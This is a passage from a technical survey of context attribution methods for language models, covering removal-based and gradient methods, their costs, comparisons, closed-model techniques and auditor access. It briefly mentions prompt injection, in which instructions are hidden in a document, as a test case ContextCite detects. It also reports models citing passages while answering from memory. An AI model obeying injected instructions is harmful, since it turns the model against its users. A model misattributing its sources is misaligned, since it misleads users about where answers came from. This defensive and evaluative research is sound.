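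*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient version of AttnLRP that takes one backward pass with modified rules. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP to study the prompts of language models that design optimisation algorithms. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to reduce false statements by models that process more than text. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a later variant, DynamicLRP, which works on the graph of operations that differentiation software records. The paper's title describes DynamicLRP as "model-agnostic", but the method still requires white-box access.

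### Removing parts of the prompt

The simplest query-based method is occlusion applied to text, usually called leave-one-out:

score of part i = log p(response | full prompt) − log p(response | prompt without part i)

If removing a sentence lowers the log-probability from −2 to −5, its score is 3, which means the response became about 20 times less likely. Like occlusion in general, leave-one-out can miss a fact stated in two sentences.

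ContextCite removes many sentences at once and fits a sparse linear surrogate, much as LIME does:

1. Drop each sentence of the context with probability 1/2.
2. Run the model on the shortened prompt and record the probability p of the original response.
3. Convert p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and is therefore easier to fit with a linear function.
4. Repeat this and fit the function with Lasso. Its coefficients are the scores.

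Without the Lasso penalty, the scores would approach Banzhaf values as the number of shortened prompts grew. The penalty reduces the number of shortened prompts needed because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 for a context of 98 sentences, whereas ordinary regression would need at least 99.

ContextCite was also tested on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

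A linear surrogate can't show that "not" and "bad" have a different effect together than separately. *SPEX* (2025) introduced a query-based search for such interactions that can handle over 1,000 features if only a few interactions matter, but it needs about 20,000 runs for 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed that if a combination of words matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Their method, *ProxySPEX*, uses this regularity to reduce the number of runs roughly tenfold. Decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure, so ProxySPEX fits a series of trees to the model's outputs on masked prompts, with each tree correcting the errors of those before it. It then rewrites the trees as a sum of terms, one per combination, and keeps the largest terms.

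On average, ProxySPEX reproduced the model's outputs 15% to 25% better than a linear function fitted with Lasso. But its explanations are harder to read. They needed about 200 terms to keep their full accuracy, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that researchers struggle to interpret complex combinations of words.

### What a 10,000-token prompt costs

Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens in 500 sentences, and we want to score them for a short response. The estimate below counts a backward pass as two runs, a common rule of thumb, and excludes the response itself.

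| Method | Runs of the model | Tokens processed, or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out by token | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Leave-one-out by sentence | 500 | 5 million |
| ContextCite by sentence | 32 to 256 | 0.16 to 1.3 million |
| ProxySPEX by sentence | 9,000 to 36,000 | 90 to 360 million |
| Gradient, all tokens | 1, plus 1 backward pass | 30,000 |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 steps | 20, plus 20 backward passes | 600,000 |

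The figures for ContextCite and ProxySPEX are based on the numbers of runs used in the methods' original tests, but a 500-sentence prompt may need more than 32 runs. Still, scoring every token with the gradient takes less than a thousandth of the compute needed to remove each token separately. Scoring sentences instead of tokens removes much of this difference, and ContextCite can take less compute than Integrated Gradients.

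AttriBoT, a 2025 method, speeds up leave-one-out with other shortcuts. It reuses the computation for the text before the removed part, which roughly halves the work on average. It also scores large blocks of text first, then the smaller parts of only the highest-scoring blocks. With 50 paragraphs of ten sentences each, scoring the paragraphs and then the sentences in the top five takes 100 runs instead of 500.

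*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to estimate how removing each token would change the output. It gives each token a variable w that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (removed). The gradient at 0 shows how the output starts to change, but removal takes w all the way to 1. If the output changes by −w − 2w², the gradient predicts a change of −1, while removal changes the output by −3. The algorithm estimates the curvature that the gradient at 0 leaves out, for all tokens at once, by differentiating the gradient along random directions. It then measures the effect of removing the few tokens whose estimates seem least reliable.

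If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, the number of calls depends on the desired accuracy, not the length of the prompt. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm limited to calls of this kind can do better by more than a constant factor. But each call takes more computation than an ordinary run, and their only experiment used 12 passages and a model with a billion parameters. They acknowledge that removing each passage might have been faster.

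### Comparisons on real prompts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, attention weights, text similarity and the size of the gradient, on two question-answering data sets and one of news summaries. With 32 shortened prompts, ContextCite matched or beat all of them. Both of their tests measured the effect of removing sentences, which favours methods that work by removing sentences. The gradient method they chose measures only sensitivity.

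Walker and Ewetz compared attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, on models that reason step by step. The final answer of such a model depends heavily on its own earlier text. Many methods score only the prompt's direct influence on the sentences being explained and ignore the influence that passes through the steps in between. Walker and Ewetz's framework, CAGE, traces the influence through those steps.

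Suppose a prompt has two sentences and the model writes one intermediate step before its answer. The answer draws 10% of its score from each prompt sentence and 80% from the step. The step draws 25% from the first sentence and 75% from the second. Counting only direct influence, the two sentences look equally important. CAGE gives:

- First sentence: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3
- Second sentence: 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7

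CAGE can take its scores from either family, but it sets negative scores to zero, so it can't show that a sentence counted against the answer. The table gives results with CAGE on arithmetic problems to which Walker and Ewetz added irrelevant sentences. Coverage is the share of relevant sentences that received roughly an equal part of the total score. The deletion test replaces the highest-scoring sentences first.

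| Model | Coverage, Integrated Gradients | Coverage, removal | Deletion, Integrated Gradients | Deletion, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.635 | 0.420 | 0.229 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.151 | 0.437 | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 0.414 | 0.442 | 0.297 | 0.184 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 0.580 | 0.425 | 0.196 | 0.154 |

Higher coverage and lower deletion scores are better. Removal scored best on every deletion test, but the test favours it because both replace sentences with end-of-text tokens. On coverage, each method scored best on two models. Coverage is also biased, because it penalises a method for correctly showing that the model relied mostly on one sentence. Tracing the intermediate steps often mattered as much as the choice of family. For removal on the larger Llama model, it raised coverage from 0.262 to 0.437.

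Both families can also mislead a user who wants to know whether an answer came from the prompt. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original answer, it must have relied on memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model. In these cases, the larger models usually still cited a passage.

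They then tested how well ten methods detected these cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods that compare the probability of the disputed token with and without the context scored 0.79 on average, and those that make the same comparison over the whole sentence scored about 0.7. Methods that score individual passages, including leave-one-out, scored between 0.59 and 0.67. Even the best result was too weak to act on, because it reflects the knowledge the model had rather than the knowledge it used.

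The rule for converting scores into labels can make this worse. One rule in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* discards negative leave-one-out scores and credits every passage with at least an average share of the remaining total. Some passage always meets that threshold if any score is even slightly positive, so the rule then credits the prompt with part of the answer.

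### Models trained on missing text

Altered prompts, like altered photographs, can be unlike anything in the training data. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue that removing or masking text is a valid test only if the model's training included the same kind of gap. They also reject gradients as a substitute, because gradients measure the effect of a tiny change and users want to know the effect of removing a word.

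One solution is to train the model to fill in masked tokens, as Steerling-8B was, so that a mask is a familiar sign of missing information. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the averages for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

The argument that altered prompts are unlike a model's training data is strongest for masks and end-of-text tokens in the middle of a prompt, which most models rarely or never see in training. It is weaker for deleting a whole sentence, since the remaining text often reads normally. Retraining a model on masked text would make masks familiar, but nobody outside the company can retrain a closed model. Familiar masks also don't help when two sentences state the same fact, because masking one leaves the fact in the other.

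### Closed models

Some methods need the model's probabilities but not its gradients. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) score a token by comparing the probability of the response given the actual prompt with its average probability over every token that could fill that position. Each token is weighted by its probability in that position, according to the model. Suppose only two words fit, they are equally likely, and the response has a probability of 0.8 with the actual word and 0.2 with the other. The average is 0.5, so the actual word's score is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. This is a form of conditional replacement, and it gives little weight to unnatural prompts. Computing the average exactly would require running the model once for every token in the vocabulary, although most tokens contribute very little.

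Shilpika and colleagues note that these probabilities are easy to get from a model on one's own computer, but not from a chatbot or a vendor's interface. If the interface returns only text, the explainer can't measure how likely the original response was. Estimating gradients from queries doesn't work directly either, because the interface accepts tokens, not slightly altered embeddings.

Rauba and colleagues work around this by comparing samples of responses. They swap a token for a near neighbour, collect several responses to each version of the prompt, and use a separate model to measure how similar the responses are. The token matters if responses to the two prompts differ more than responses to the same prompt do. In one of their examples, a request for legal advice, the answers depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. Like a gradient, this method measures sensitivity.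 It is also slow. With one neighbour and 20 responses per token, a 10,000-token prompt would need 200,000 responses, plus 20 for the original.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, do most of the computation in advance. They collect prompts and responses from the closed model and train a surrogate to give matching pairs a low "energy" and mismatched pairs a high one. They then use the surrogate to train a second network to pick the prompt sentences that best match a chosen part of a response. The gradients come from the surrogate, much as Baehrens and colleagues took theirs from a smooth imitation of the model in 2009.

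The second network needs no further queries after training. But Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal. A sentence can match a response without having caused it, for example when a model answers from memory and a passage happens to contain the same answer.

### Who can get inside a closed model

A closed model's developer can run a backward pass on it, but outsiders need the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors should have white-box access, which would let them attack the model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities. They also argued that auditors should see documents on how the developer trained and tested the model.

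For attribution alone, the comparisons above give this argument limited support. Gradient methods took far less computation than removal methods but were not consistently more accurate, and the tests used models with at most eight billion parameters. The argument is stronger for questions about hidden units, which researchers cannot answer through an interface that returns only text.

De facto white-box access, which lets auditors run analyses but not copy the weights, would be enough for either purpose. The auditors would still need some assurance that the analyses ran on the model the public uses. They could test this roughly by removing the highest-scoring sentences from prompts sent through the public interface and checking whether the responses change.
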